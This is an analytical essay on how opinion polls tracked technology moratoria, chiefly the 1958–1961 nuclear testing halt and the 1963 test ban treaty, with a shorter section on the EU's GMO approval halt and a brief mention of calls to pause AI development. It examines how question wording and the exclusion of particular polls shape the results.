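# Public Opinion Polls and Technology Moratoria: Nuclear Testing, GMOs and the AI Pause

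## The two moratoria and what it means for opinion to track them

A technology moratorium is a temporary halt to developing, testing or selling a technology, usually while governments work out permanent rules. Two such halts have long polling records. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from late 1958 to September 1961, and in 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. From the late 1990s to 2004, the European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which are organisms whose genes scientists have altered directly. Since 2023, pollsters have asked the public whether companies should slow or pause the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The two older polling records can help show how closely government decisions to halt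 a technology match majority opinion.

### The halts and their dates

The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. The "Bravo" test, which the United States set off in the Pacific at the end of February 1954, made fallout (the radioactive dust from an explosion) a public worry. Bravo was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to one crew member's death. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, though its internal studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

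Nuclear testing became a partisan issue in the 1956 presidential election. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate who lost to President Eisenhower, proposed a unilateral halt, in which the United States would stop testing without a promise from the Soviet Union to do the same. He meant it as a step towards an agreement between the two countries. For a few months, then, poll answers about stopping tests also reflected, to some extent, what people thought of Stevenson.

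The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to testing at the end of March 1958. On 22 August Eisenhower offered an agreed halt, in which the United States would stop for one year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through last tests in September and October, and treaty talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the testing moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961. The moratorium rested on mutual promises, without a treaty.

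The Soviet Union announced its return to testing on 30 August 1961, and Burr and Montford date its break with the moratorium to 1 September. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September but did not begin atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, in a series that ended on 3 November, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The three powers signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October. A poll on "the test ban" may therefore be about the 1958 halt, the 1961 and 1962 decisions to resume testing, or the 1963 treaty, and someone could favour all of them without contradiction.

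The European moratorium is harder to date because no law declared it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 3 April 1996* (1996) opened the European market to a soya bean that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. The first shipments reached Germany and the Netherlands that November. *Row deepens over genetic engineering* (Arthur, 1996) reported that they mixed modified and ordinary beans that could not be separated, and British consumer groups and supermarkets were soon demanding labels or separate supplies.

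Approvals then stopped. A press chronology on Enviweb, a Czech environmental news site, dates the last approvals of modified foods to April 1998 and the last approval of live plants, two varieties of carnation, to October 1998. Environment ministers rejected a French and Greek call for a formal moratorium in June 1999, but BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) noted that the rules they agreed on would in effect stop new approvals for years. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. Seven other states promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach". The Independent reported that approvals needed a qualified majority, a weighted vote of the member states, and that the first five states could together block one. A Commission spokesman told the paper that no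 proposal had reached that majority for a year.

The start date of the GMO moratorium is disputed. The United States and Canada, which challenged it at the World Trade Organization (WTO), said it began in October 1998. The WTO's panel found that a moratorium was in force from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was established. The European side denied that there had been one. The University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006) reproduces the official summary, which gives all three positions. Counting from the last food approvals puts the start fourteen months before the panel's date, so a poll taken in between would fall before the moratorium on one dating and during it on the other. The end is clearer. On 19 May 2004 the Commission approved Bt11, a pest-resistant sweet corn, after the member states failed to reach a decision. Scott points out in *Euro GM moratorium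 ends* that the approval covered the corn as food and did not allow farmers to grow it.

No government has imposed a moratorium on AI so far. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and calls to slow development returned in 2026. Polls can show what people say they want, but not yet whether public opinion led to a general halt, because none has happened.

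### What a poll can measure

A pollster interviews a sample, often about a thousand people, and uses their answers to estimate those of the whole population. Chance in drawing the sample introduces an error. If a share $p$ of a random sample of $n$ people gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which comes to about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people who split evenly. Two polls each have their own error, so the gap between them has to exceed about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Practical samples are messier than the formula assumes. The political scientists Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, asked for a change of at least 6 points before they counted American opinion as having moved. None of this arithmetic covers the other sources of error, such as a loaded question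 or a group of people who refuse to be interviewed.

Support for a halt also depends on whether people who answer "don't know" are counted. Suppose 45% favour a halt, 35% oppose it and 20% don't know. Among the whole public, the halt has a plurality, the largest share but less than half. Among those who gave an opinion, it has a majority of 56% to 44%. Both figures are correct, but a comparison over time goes wrong if it uses one figure for one year and the other for the next.

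Pollsters also choose between open questions, which people answer in their own words, and closed ones, which offer fixed choices. The choice matters most when measuring salience, or how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. When people are asked openly to name the country's biggest problem, they mention whatever is already on their minds. A closed question such as "How worried are you about fallout?" brings up the issue for them. The same public can therefore express high concern about fallout on the closed question and hardly mention it on the open one.

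Salience can also differ within a subject. Graham (1989) drew on more than 500 surveys for the dissertation *The Politics of Failure* and found that Americans' awareness, knowledge and interest were about twice as high for nuclear weapons as for arms control talks and agreements. A government deciding on a test ban was therefore dealing with the part of the subject that people followed less.

Two questions on the same topic can produce opposite majorities even when no one is confused. In a hypothetical public, 30% want their country to stop testing whatever the rival does, 35% want it to stop only if the rival stops too, and 35% want it to go on testing regardless. A poll on a unilateral halt would find 70% against, while a poll on an agreed halt would find 65% in favour. The middle group is in the majority both times without changing its view. A headline that reports either result as "the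 public's view of testing" omits whether the rival would stop too. The same can happen with AI, where a pace question (is development too fast, too slow or about right?) and a pause question (should it stop for a time?) measure different things, and the pause question may carry a condition of its own.

### Three tests: level, timing and influence

Policy can be said to have "tracked" opinion in three senses. The first is level, meaning that a majority wanted what the government did. The second is timing, meaning that opinion moved before the decision. The third is influence, which requires evidence that decision-makers knew of the polls and acted on them. A decision can meet any one of these tests and fail the other two.

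Level is the easiest to check, provided the question in the poll matches the decision. Eisenhower's offer of August 1958 was an agreed halt, and a poll on a unilateral halt cannot show whether the public wanted it. The size of the majority probably matters too. Graham compared polls with government decisions in four American arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980 and arrived at a ladder:

| Share in favour | Effect on policy, according to Graham |
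|---|---|
| Under 50% | Rarely influences decision-makers |
| 50–59% | A popular president can defy it, at some political risk |
| 60–69% | Influences policy even against powerful agencies |
| 70–79% | Drives the decision and deters opponents from challenging it |
| 80% and over | Sweeps opposition away |

The ladder's steps look more exact than four cases from one country can justify. The test ban was one of those cases, so its fit is not independent evidence for the ladder.

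The standard reference on timing is Page and Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), which compared changes in American policy preferences with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens illustrates this kind of design by asking whether spending on the space programme falls over a period when public support for that spending falls. Changes in the same direction count as congruent. Page and Shapiro found "considerable congruence", especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They concluded that opinion was often a proximate cause of policy and affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against inferring that American government was responsive in every case.

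Page and Shapiro measure whether opinion and policy move in the same direction, which differs from the test of level, whether a majority supports the policy. If support for a halt rises from 25% to 40% and the government then halts, the two changes are congruent even though most people never wanted the halt. (Elsewhere in these chapters, congruence means a match between what most people say they want and what the government does.) In their later work, Page and Shapiro examined 1,128 repeated survey questions and found that opinion never moved by as much as 6 points on 58% of them. If a steady majority favours a policy for years before the government adopts it, the decision passes the test of level, but the test of timing cannot be applied because there is no shift in opinion to compare with the date of the decision.

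Congruence between opinion and policy does not show that opinion caused the policy, even when opinion moves first. Page (1994) himself noted in *Democratic Responsiveness* that the public may adopt whatever position leaders take, or that a third factor may drive both. The Bravo accident is a plausible third factor, since it could have alarmed voters and made a president want a way out of testing without either reacting to the other.

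Leaders can also shift public opinion before they act. In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey found that television news content accounted for much of the change in Americans' policy preferences between surveys, and that popular presidents tended to pull opinion their way. A popular president who campaigns for a treaty, sees support rise and then signs it will pass the timing test, even though he started the shift in opinion. But on nuclear policy, Graham found mass attitudes fairly resistant to pressure from policy-makers and more responsive to events that people learned of through the media. If he is right, a rise in support before a decision on testing is better evidence of public pressure than it would be on most other subjects.

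The timing test can also err in the other direction. Politicians who expect to face voters have a reason to act before opinion turns against them, as Page and Shapiro describe in their 1988 paper. Policy then changes first and the polls may never move, even though fear of the public caused the change.

Only evidence about the decision-makers can distinguish between these possibilities, and Graham insisted on documents from the time over later interviews. It also matters whose opinion the documents refer to. In May 1954 Eisenhower told his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he saw a moratorium as a chance to correct that impression. He was talking about America's image in the world, which surveys of American voters don't measure. Graham adds that government leaders usually mistake the views of a politically active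 minority, less than a tenth of the public, for public opinion.

In the European declarations of June 1999, reproduced in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), the five blocking states cited "the need to restore public and market confidence", and the seven others spoke of "increasing public concern". Neither group mentioned a survey. The declarations are good evidence that ministers believed the public was worried, or found it useful to say so, but that belief could have come from polls, newspapers, campaigners or supermarkets.

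## How American answers changed with the question: stopping tests alone or by agreement

Between 1946 and 1963, American pollsters who asked about nuclear tests mainly asked either whether the United States should continue testing or whether it should join the Soviet Union in an agreement to stop. Graham gathered the questions from 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of an elite sample, and sorted the answers into two series, one for each type of question. Support for continued testing averaged 60% and opposition averaged 28%, but support for an agreement to stop averaged 67%.

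These are plain averages of poll results, so a poll of Minnesotans counts for as much as a poll of the whole country. They also give more weight to the years with the most polls. Graham's appendix of questions includes several about the 1946 tests at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, and two of those polls found 43% and 51% in favour of testing. It then has no question on whether to test until April 1954, a few weeks after the Bravo accident. The first question about an agreed halt dates from March 1955. Apart from the 1946 questions, the two series therefore cover less than ten years.

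### Two Gallup questions on one graph

In April 1957 Gallup asked Americans whether the United States should stop its tests if "all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop" theirs. Yes was the answer of 64%, while 28% said no and 8% had no opinion. In April 1958 Gallup asked whether the United States "should stop making tests with nuclear weapons and H-bombs", without mentioning any other country, and 28% said yes, 60% said no and 11% had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, support for stopping was 70% on the first question and 32% on the second.

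Both results appear in *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a press release issued by an American campaign, the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, in September 1996, just before the United Nations debated a treaty against all nuclear tests. Its graph, headed "Public support for a test ban", shows ten polls from 1957 to 1994. Support falls from 64% in 1957 to 28% in 1958 and is back at 61% in 1963. The Coalition acknowledged that one poll fell outside the usual range of 61% to 85%, and it printed the wording of every question in a separate list. Beside the 1958 question, it noted that the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

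The difference in wording between the two polls explains the drop in support for a test ban better than fear of Sputnik does. In 1955, more than two years before Sputnik, the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, found only 15% in favour of stopping hydrogen bomb tests outright. Gallup found 28% after Sputnik, so the NORC and Gallup results give no sign that the satellite hardened opinion against a unilateral halt.

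Writers can also leave out the condition when they retell a single poll. PeaceVoice, which distributes opinion articles on peace, published an account that presents the polls of 1957 and 1958 as evidence of "strong public opposition to nuclear testing" around the world. It reports that 63% of Americans "favored a nuclear test ban". That is close to the 64% Gallup found in April 1957, but Gallup had asked whether the United States should stop testing if every other nation did. A year later, when Gallup asked about stopping without mentioning other nations, 60% of Americans were opposed.

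### The same people, asked both questions

The Gallup polls are a year apart, so a change of opinion could account for some of the difference between them. NORC's surveys of 1955 and 1956 avoid this problem because the same people answered both questions in the same interview. Interviewers first asked whether the United States "should continue its hydrogen bomb tests, or should we stop them now?" In March 1955, 80% wanted to continue and 15% wanted to stop, leaving 5% with no opinion.

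The interviewers then put a second question to the 80% who wanted to continue. What did they think of an agreement to end the tests, signed by "all countries, including Russia and the United States"? Of this group, 62% called it a good idea. As a share of the whole public, that is

$$0.80 \times 0.62 = 0.496 \approx 50\%.$$

Graham adds the 15% who would have stopped without any agreement, on the assumption that they would have accepted one as well:

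$$15\% + 50\% = 65\%.$$

Another 27% of the public wanted to continue testing and thought an agreement was a bad idea. The remaining 8% had no opinion, 5% on the first question and about 3% on the second. Half the public would have answered "continue" if asked only the first question and "stop" if asked only about an agreement.

Graham's assumption about the 15% is reasonable, since someone who would stop testing regardless of what Russia did has little reason to object if Russia stops too. Without them, support for an agreement would still be 50%, nearly twice the opposition. The order of the questions is a more serious worry, because people who had just told an interviewer that the tests should continue may have welcomed a chance to sound less warlike. But Gallup asked about an agreed halt in April 1957 without NORC's first question and got almost the same result: 64% for, 28% against and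 8% with no opinion, compared with NORC's 65%, 27% and 8%. The match between two organisations' polls, taken two years apart, is some of the best evidence that support for an agreed halt was real and steady in those years.

Total support for an agreement could hold steady while more of its supporters became willing to stop alone. In NORC's figures, the 65% consists of 15% who would stop alone and 50% who would stop only by agreement. If the 28% who wanted to stop in Gallup's 1958 poll also belonged to the 64% who favoured an agreement in its 1957 poll, only 36% were still making their support conditional. The group willing to stop alone would then have nearly doubled while the total hardly changed. The size of this shift is uncertain because differences between the pollsters' wordings may account for part of it.

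The table lists the main questions in each series. The wordings and most of the percentages come from the appendix to Graham's dissertation. Gallup's results for 1957 and 1958 come from the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers.

| Date and poll | Key words of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Should the United States test?** | | |
| April 1954, Gallup | "should we call off the rest of the tests, or should we go ahead" | 71% go ahead |
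| March 1955, NORC | "should continue its hydrogen bomb tests, or should we stop them now?" | 80% continue, 15% stop |
| April 1958, Gallup | "should stop making tests with nuclear weapons and H-bombs" | 60% no, 28% yes |
| May 1958, Minnesota Poll | "should make the tests, or cancel them?" | 62% make them, 24% cancel, 3% cancel if sure of Russia |
| March 1960, Minnesota Poll | Good or poor idea "to start making nuclear tests again this year?" | 28% good idea, 51% poor idea |
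| September 1961, Minnesota Poll | "Do you approve or disapprove of our action?" (resuming tests after Russia did) | 89% approve |
| November 1961, Iowa Poll | "should resume testing or not?" (in the atmosphere) | 55% resume, 32% not |
| April 1962, Iowa Poll | The same question | 61% resume, 23% not |
| **Should there be an agreement to stop?** | | |
| March 1955, NORC | "all countries, including Russia and the United States, would sign an agreement" | 65% accept, 27% oppose (both questions combined) |
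| April 1957, Gallup | "all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop" | 64% should stop, 28% should not |
| August 1963, Gallup | "should vote approval of this ban, or not?" (the Senate) | 63% yes, 17% no, among the 77% who had heard of the treaty |
| October 1963, Iowa Poll | "favor or oppose the United States signing the nuclear test ban treaty" | 69% favour, 13% oppose |
| December 1963, University of Michigan | "a good idea or a bad idea for our country to sign" | 64% good, 17% bad, among the 73% who had heard of it |

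The questions in the second series also covered different things. NORC asked about hydrogen bomb tests, Gallup asked in 1957 about tests of all nuclear weapons, and the 1963 polls were about a treaty that still allowed underground tests. President Kennedy had also endorsed the treaty by then, so the 1963 figures include whatever support his backing added.

### Volatile or stable?

When Graham wrote, the leading theories of public opinion held that Americans' views on foreign policy were unstable. The political scientist Gabriel Almond had argued in 1950 that these views swung with the public's mood. Eugene Rosi took a similar view of the polls on nuclear tests in a 1965 article in *Public Opinion Quarterly* and in related work. By Graham's account, Rosi was the first to notice that Americans answered differently about stopping tests alone and stopping them by agreement, but he still concluded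 that their attitudes were volatile. Most later writers on the test ban relied on Rosi.

To show how the public could seem volatile, Graham plots every question on one graph, counting both opposition to testing and support for an agreement as support for restraint. The results jump up and down from poll to poll, and he concedes that officials who glanced at the polls as they came in could reasonably have thought the public volatile. When he separates the two kinds of question, he finds that the answers are mostly stable.

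His figures allow a rough check on how much the separation explains. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average, is 14.5 points for support in the testing series. For the agreement series, Graham gives 13.4 points in one place and 14.4 in another. Suppose that the two series contain equal numbers of polls and that opposition to testing varied about as much as support for it. Using the larger figure for the agreement series, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the combined polls would be

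$$\frac{14.5^2+14.4^2}{2}+\left(\frac{67-28}{2}\right)^2 \approx 209+380=589,$$

which gives a standard deviation of about 24 points. The second term, 380, comes entirely from the distance between the average opposition to testing (28%) and the average support for an agreement (67%). On these assumptions, nearly two-thirds of the apparent volatility comes from mixing two questions.

Graham is therefore right about the largest source of the swings. But a standard deviation of 14 points within each series is still large. His polls averaged about 1,500 people, and random sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points at that size. Nearly all the variation within each series must come from changes in wording, differences between places or real changes of opinion.

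Some evidence suggests that opinion really changed between 1954 and 1958, the years that Rosi studied most closely, according to Graham. Support for going ahead with tests was 71% in Gallup's poll of April 1954 and between 80% and 84% in three NORC polls of 1955 and 1956. By April 1958 it had fallen to 60% in Gallup's poll, and the Minnesota Poll found 62% a month later. The NORC figures were high partly because of the wording. In 1954 Gallup had told respondents that some people wanted to call off the tests, while NORC's interviewers mentioned no critics.

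Wording explains the 11-point fall between Gallup's own polls of 1954 and 1958 less well. The 1958 question didn't mention critics either, which should have raised support for testing if it had any effect. But Gallup phrased it as a proposal to stop, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes. Part of the fall was probably real, but the majority stayed on the same side throughout, so opinion was much steadier than the combined graph suggests.

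### The questions that Graham left out

Graham's case for stability also relies on excluding some awkward questions. Dropping three from the testing series raises average support from 60% to 63% and cuts the standard deviation from 14.5 to 12.6 points. Dropping another three from the agreement series raises the average from 67% to 73% and cuts the standard deviation to 10.7 points. He then describes the variation in both series as "approximately 10 percent", which understates it for the testing series.

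The polls Graham removes from the testing series include Gallup's from November 1961 and January 1962. In both, Gallup asked whether the United States, which was already testing underground, should test in the atmosphere. Graham argues, correctly, that people who said no were not necessarily against testing in general. But Gallup asked about atmospheric tests again in March 1962 and found what Graham calls consensus support, meaning 60% to 69%. The same argument applies to that poll, yet he doesn't list it among his exclusions. Removing the two low results and keeping the high one makes support look stronger and steadier.

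These three Gallup polls also show how a small change in wording can look like a change in opinion. In November and January, interviewers reminded people that the country was already testing underground. In March they left the reminder out. Nationally, more people opposed atmospheric tests than supported them in November, but by March at least 60% were in favour. In the Iowa Poll, which asked the same question both times without the reminder, support rose only 6 points, from 55% in November to 61% in April. Iowans did not represent the whole nation, but the comparison suggests that dropping the reminder caused some of Gallup's swing.

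The third exclusion is the Minnesota Poll of March 1960, the only survey in the period in which a majority opposed American testing. In that poll, 28% thought it a good idea to start testing again that year and 51% thought it a poor one. Less than two years earlier, 62% of Minnesotans had wanted the government to go ahead with its tests. By January 1961, according to Graham, at least half of the poll's respondents again favoured testing.

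In Minnesota, 51% opposed new tests in March 1960. Graham treats this result as a rare exception and points out that it came during the testing moratorium. The moratorium may explain it. The Soviet Union had also refrained from testing for more than a year, so anyone who wanted to stop only if the rival stopped had reason to oppose new tests. In NORC's 1955 figures, 50% would stop only by agreement, and they would be expected to support testing when the Soviet Union tested and oppose it when the Soviet Union refrained. Opinion in Minnesota roughly fit this pattern, as 89% approved of new tests in September 1961, after the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium.

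A 1980s poll covers the same situation, in which the rival has stopped but no treaty exists. The Soviet Union halted its tests in August 1985, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Back Atom Test Ban* reported Gallup's results from April 1986. In that poll, 56% said the United States should stop testing as long as the Soviet halt continued, and 35% disagreed. That majority is similar in size to Minnesota's in 1960 and smaller than the 69% to 85% who supported a ban by agreement in the polls the Coalition lists from the late 1970s and 1980s.

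Opinion in spring 1958 fits this explanation less well. The Soviet Union had announced a halt at the end of March, yet in April 60% of Americans still opposed stopping their own tests. They may not have believed the announcement, or may have thought it unfair, since the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests and the United States was about to begin one. Minnesotans' answers in 1960 also show little sign of the condition. When interviewers asked about the disadvantages of new tests, only 4% mentioned that other countries would start testing too.

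The wording of the Minnesota questions makes the later return of support for testing hard to interpret. In March 1960 interviewers asked about the advantages and disadvantages of new tests before asking for an overall opinion. In January 1961 they instead explained that the country had stopped testing in the hope of a treaty and that no treaty "has yet been signed", then asked what the country should do "in view of that". This gave people a reason to resume tests just before they answered. Some Minnesotans probably lost patience with the talks, but the two polls can't show how many.

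Graham's decision to drop the March 1960 poll therefore looks unnecessary, and it seems to weaken his own argument slightly. By wording alone, the poll belongs with the testing questions, because interviewers asked what the United States should do. But both sides were observing a halt at the time, so the question was closer to one about a mutual halt.

### Proposals with a name attached

Graham had trouble elsewhere with questions that fit neither series. During the 1956 presidential campaign and for six months afterwards, opinion on testing split sharply along party lines. His table of how the parties and other groups divided over continued testing includes a NORC survey from November 1956. The only question on tests from that survey in his appendix is about Adlai Stevenson's proposal to "take the lead" in offering to stop, "assuming Russia and England will do the same". That condition makes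 it a question about an agreed halt. The question also names Stevenson, whom most voters were about to reject or had just rejected.

In the same month, one Minnesota Poll question asked only whether people agreed more with Stevenson or with Eisenhower on hydrogen bomb tests. Someone who answered "Eisenhower" could have wanted to continue testing, wanted a treaty with inspections, or simply liked Eisenhower. Such a question can't measure support for a halt, though it can predict how the issue will affect an election.

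The three questions that Graham removes from the agreement series raise the same difficulty. In one, the pollster presented the test ban as a Russian proposal, which fits a Gallup question of January 1958. Interviewers attributed a ban of two or three years to Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet prime minister, and added the condition "if Russia also agrees". In another, from November 1963, the Harris organisation asked whether people agreed with Senator Barry Goldwater that the country "should not have signed" the treaty. Graham believes that these questions understate support for an agreement in general. They may well do so, but governments have to decide on particular agreements. An American president who wanted to accept a Soviet offer would have had to defend it as a Soviet offer, so a poll that named the Soviet prime minister was a fair test of how the public would respond.

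Graham's third exclusion has a stronger justification. It involved a filter question, one that interviewers use to find out whether a person has heard of a subject before they ask for an opinion. Everyone who fails the filter ends up among those with no answer. In August 1963, for example, 77% of Gallup's respondents had heard of the agreement with Russia, and 63% of those wanted the Senate to approve it. As a share of the whole sample, that is

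$$0.77 \times 0.63 \approx 49\%.$$

Among people who knew about the treaty, 63% supported it, but these supporters made up just under half of all adults in Gallup's poll. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers lists the same poll with slightly different figures (61% for approval, 18% against and 21% with no opinion) and doesn't mention whether respondents had heard of the treaty. The 1963 bar on its graph therefore appears to represent only people who had, while the bars beside it represent the whole public.

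### Favouring an agreement and doubting that it would hold

Americans supported an agreed halt while deeply distrusting the Soviet Union. In April 1957, when Gallup found 64% in favour, the Minnesota Poll asked whether Russia could be counted on to halt its tests if the United States agreed to stop. Graham records that 87% thought not. If Minnesotans were typical of the country, at least half of Americans (64 + 87 − 100 = 51%) both favoured stopping if other nations agreed and doubted that Russia would keep its promise. In September 1958, with talks about to open in Geneva, only 21% of Minnesotans expected the three powers to reach an agreement, and 67% expected them to fail.

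These answers are compatible, because Gallup had asked people to imagine that every other nation had already agreed, and they could favour stopping in that case without thinking it likely. Graham describes the majority as favouring an agreement with some form of verification, or checks that the other side is keeping its word. But neither NORC in 1955 nor Gallup in 1957 mentioned inspections. Their figures show support for a halt that the rival joins, and respondents could make their own assumptions about how anyone would know it had. In July 1957 Minnesota's state poll described a Russian offer that included a plan to supervise the agreement, and 80% still said they couldn't count on Russia to live up to it.

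Sceptics can argue that such support is only a wish, an argument that came up again in the 1980s, when American campaigners called for both superpowers to "freeze" their nuclear weapons. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* described a survey in which 75% of non-evangelicals favoured a freeze, but only 22% of the general public favoured a unilateral one. About three-quarters of the public doubted that the Soviet Union would allow inspections on its territory. The magazine suggested that evangelicals' apparent support might only express what people would like to see "under ideal circumstances".

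The 1963 polls are evidence against dismissing the earlier answers in this way. By then there was a signed treaty, which 69% of Iowans favoured and 13% opposed. Distrust had hardly faded. In November 1963 Harris found that 73% of Americans saw no real change in Russia's attitude to peace. People could evidently support a particular treaty with a government they didn't trust. However, this treaty required less trust than the agreements in the earlier questions, because it let the United States keep testing underground.

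A pollster could have covered most of this with one question offering three choices: stop testing whatever the rival does, stop only if the rival stops too, or continue regardless. Gallup came close in July 1958, when it polled an elite sample and sorted the answers into a halt "even if unilateral", a halt given assurances from the Russians, and no halt. None of the national polls in Graham's appendix offered the general public these three choices.

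## Why worry about fallout did not become opposition to testing

Fallout gave Americans a reason to stop their own tests whatever the Soviet Union did, because every American test in the atmosphere added to the fallout. Campaigners hoped people would hear about fallout, learn what it was, start to worry and then turn against the tests. Polls from 1955 to 1963 show that most Americans learned about fallout and many came to think it dangerous, but few gave it as a reason to stop testing.

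### From hearing about fallout to worrying about it

In March 1955, a year after the Bravo accident, Gallup asked people what the "fallout" of an H-bomb was, and 17% answered correctly. By November 1961, 56% could. Graham found no larger gain in public knowledge on any nuclear or arms control subject. In a University of Michigan survey from April 1957, 33% had heard nothing about radioactive fallout, 37% had heard of it but could say little or nothing definite, and 27% gave some facts. Gallup's question only tested whether people knew what the word referred to, so they could answer correctly without any idea of how much radiation they were receiving or what it might do to them.

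Worry is harder to track because Gallup changed the question each time. In April 1957 Gallup asked whether there was "real danger" from the fallout of tests "now being done", and 52% said yes. In April 1958 a large plurality thought fallout was likely to threaten the health of future generations if the tests continued. In November 1961 Gallup asked whether the air already held enough fallout to endanger people, and 61% thought it did not.

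These figures don't prove that worry fell, because someone could have given the worried answer in 1957 and 1958 and the calm one in 1961 without changing their mind. The 61% is still striking, because the Soviet Union had just set off about 50 atmospheric nuclear explosions in 60 days. In the same poll, only 15% said that fears about "nuclear war or fallout" had affected their outlook or their plans. Graham counts this group as concerned about fallout, though some of them may have been thinking only of war.

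### From worry to opposition

The largest drop came between worrying about fallout and opposing the tests because of it. Graham estimates that only about 10% to 20% of the public gave fallout as their reason for stopping tests or supporting a treaty. Two state polls in his appendix show how small the group was. In May 1958, 24% of Minnesotans wanted the government to cancel that year's tests, and 44% of those gave fallout or harm to health and nature as their main reason. As a share of everyone in the poll, that is

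$$0.24 \times 0.44 \approx 11\%.$$

In a November 1961 poll in Iowa, 32% of respondents opposed new tests in the atmosphere. Of those opponents, 36% feared the danger from testing, or about 12% of everyone polled.

In both states fallout was the most common reason for opposing tests, but few people opposed them. The estimate of how many did so because of fallout is probably a little low, since the Minnesota interviewers asked for the main reason. Someone who disliked fallout but cared more about disarmament would not have been included.

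Even when most people opposed testing, fallout doesn't seem to have been the main cause. In March 1960, 51% of Minnesotans opposed new tests, and Graham lists fallout and danger to health at 15% among the disadvantages Minnesotans named. His figures for advantages and disadvantages add up to 100% only when combined, so the share of people who mentioned fallout may have been nearer 30%. Even then, many opponents would not have mentioned it.

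Gallup's survey of April 1957 allows a more direct check, because it included questions on both the danger from fallout, which 52% thought real, and an agreed halt, which 64% favoured. According to Graham, 29% held both opinions. If the two had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been

$$0.52 \times 0.64 \approx 33\%.$$

On these figures, people who thought fallout was dangerous were no more likely than others to want even an agreed halt to testing. This comparison is sound only if Gallup asked everyone about the danger. If interviewers asked only people who had already heard of fallout, the worried group was smaller than the figures suggest and may well have favoured a halt more than others did.

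Education didn't lead people to oppose testing either. Graham uses a college degree as a rough sign that someone followed public affairs, and he finds that graduates supported testing more than the general public did. Before President Eisenhower began to speak in favour of a test ban in 1957, graduates were also especially unreceptive to the argument that fallout was a major problem.

### How much people cared

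Measures of salience differ enormously depending on whether the interviewer mentioned testing. When pollsters asked open questions about the country's main problems or the main issues in an election, between 1% and 5% named nuclear testing. When they mentioned testing or nuclear bombs themselves, an average of 34% expressed interest. Graham bases that average on six quite different questions:

| Date and poll | What people said | Share |
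|---|---|---|
| August 1946, Minnesota Poll | They were "greatly interested" in the Bikini tests | 32% |
| January 1955, NORC | They had recently talked with friends about atom or hydrogen bombs | 23% |
| March 1955, NORC | They took "a great deal of interest" in hydrogen bomb tests | 46% |
| November 1956, Minnesota Poll | Hydrogen bomb tests were a major election issue for them | 17% |
| April 1957, University of Michigan | They would be "very much interested" in news about the effects of atomic bombs on people | 60% |
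| November 1963, Opinion Research Corporation | They chose the test ban treaty from a list as an issue that most concerned them | 28% |

The average has little meaning because it combines things as different as talking about bombs with a friend and choosing a president based on the issue. The 60% is especially hard to interpret. The interviewers' example of such a story was one about whether atomic tests would "affect your health", and people may have wanted to read it out of the same interest in health that made 70% want to read about new treatments for disease.

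Open questions are a stricter test because respondents usually have to name the issue ahead of every other problem. Such questions undercount people who are only somewhat concerned about it. The timing of the polls also kept the figures low, since four of the seven open questions date from 1959, when the moratorium had stopped testing and the problem was hardly urgent. But the other polls found little more concern. In October 1956, with Stevenson campaigning on the issue, 5% named disarmament or stopping tests as important in the election. In December 1961, after both countries had resumed testing, 3% of Minnesotans named atomic bomb tests as the problem Congress should deal with first.

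The open questions mostly measure how many people put testing ahead of everything else, while the closed ones measure how many cared at least somewhat, so neither 3% nor 34% is the true level of public interest. Comparing topics within one survey is more informative. In NORC's poll of March 1955, hydrogen bomb tests attracted more interest than the dispute over Formosa, now Taiwan (36%), German rearmament (29%) or the United Nations (20%). Graham finds that testing ranked above most diplomatic subjects but below the chance of war, personal health and the economy.

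The chance of war worried far more people than testing did. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64% of Americans listed war, "especially nuclear war", as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, and that this had fallen to 16% by 1965. In 1959, between 1% and 3% of Gallup's respondents named nuclear testing as the most important problem.

Boyer takes his figures from two different sources, a study of Americans' hopes and fears and Gallup's collected polls, so the drop from 64% to 16% may partly reflect a change of question. Gallup's results from late 1962 make this more likely. In the weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, Gallup asked which national problem worried people most. Graham reports that 59% named Cuba or the chance of war in one poll and 43% in the next. A pollster asking the same question in 1959, an ordinary year, would be unlikely to find more fear of war than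 just after the crisis. Boyer is probably right that fear of war declined after 1963, but we can't tell by how much from these two percentages.

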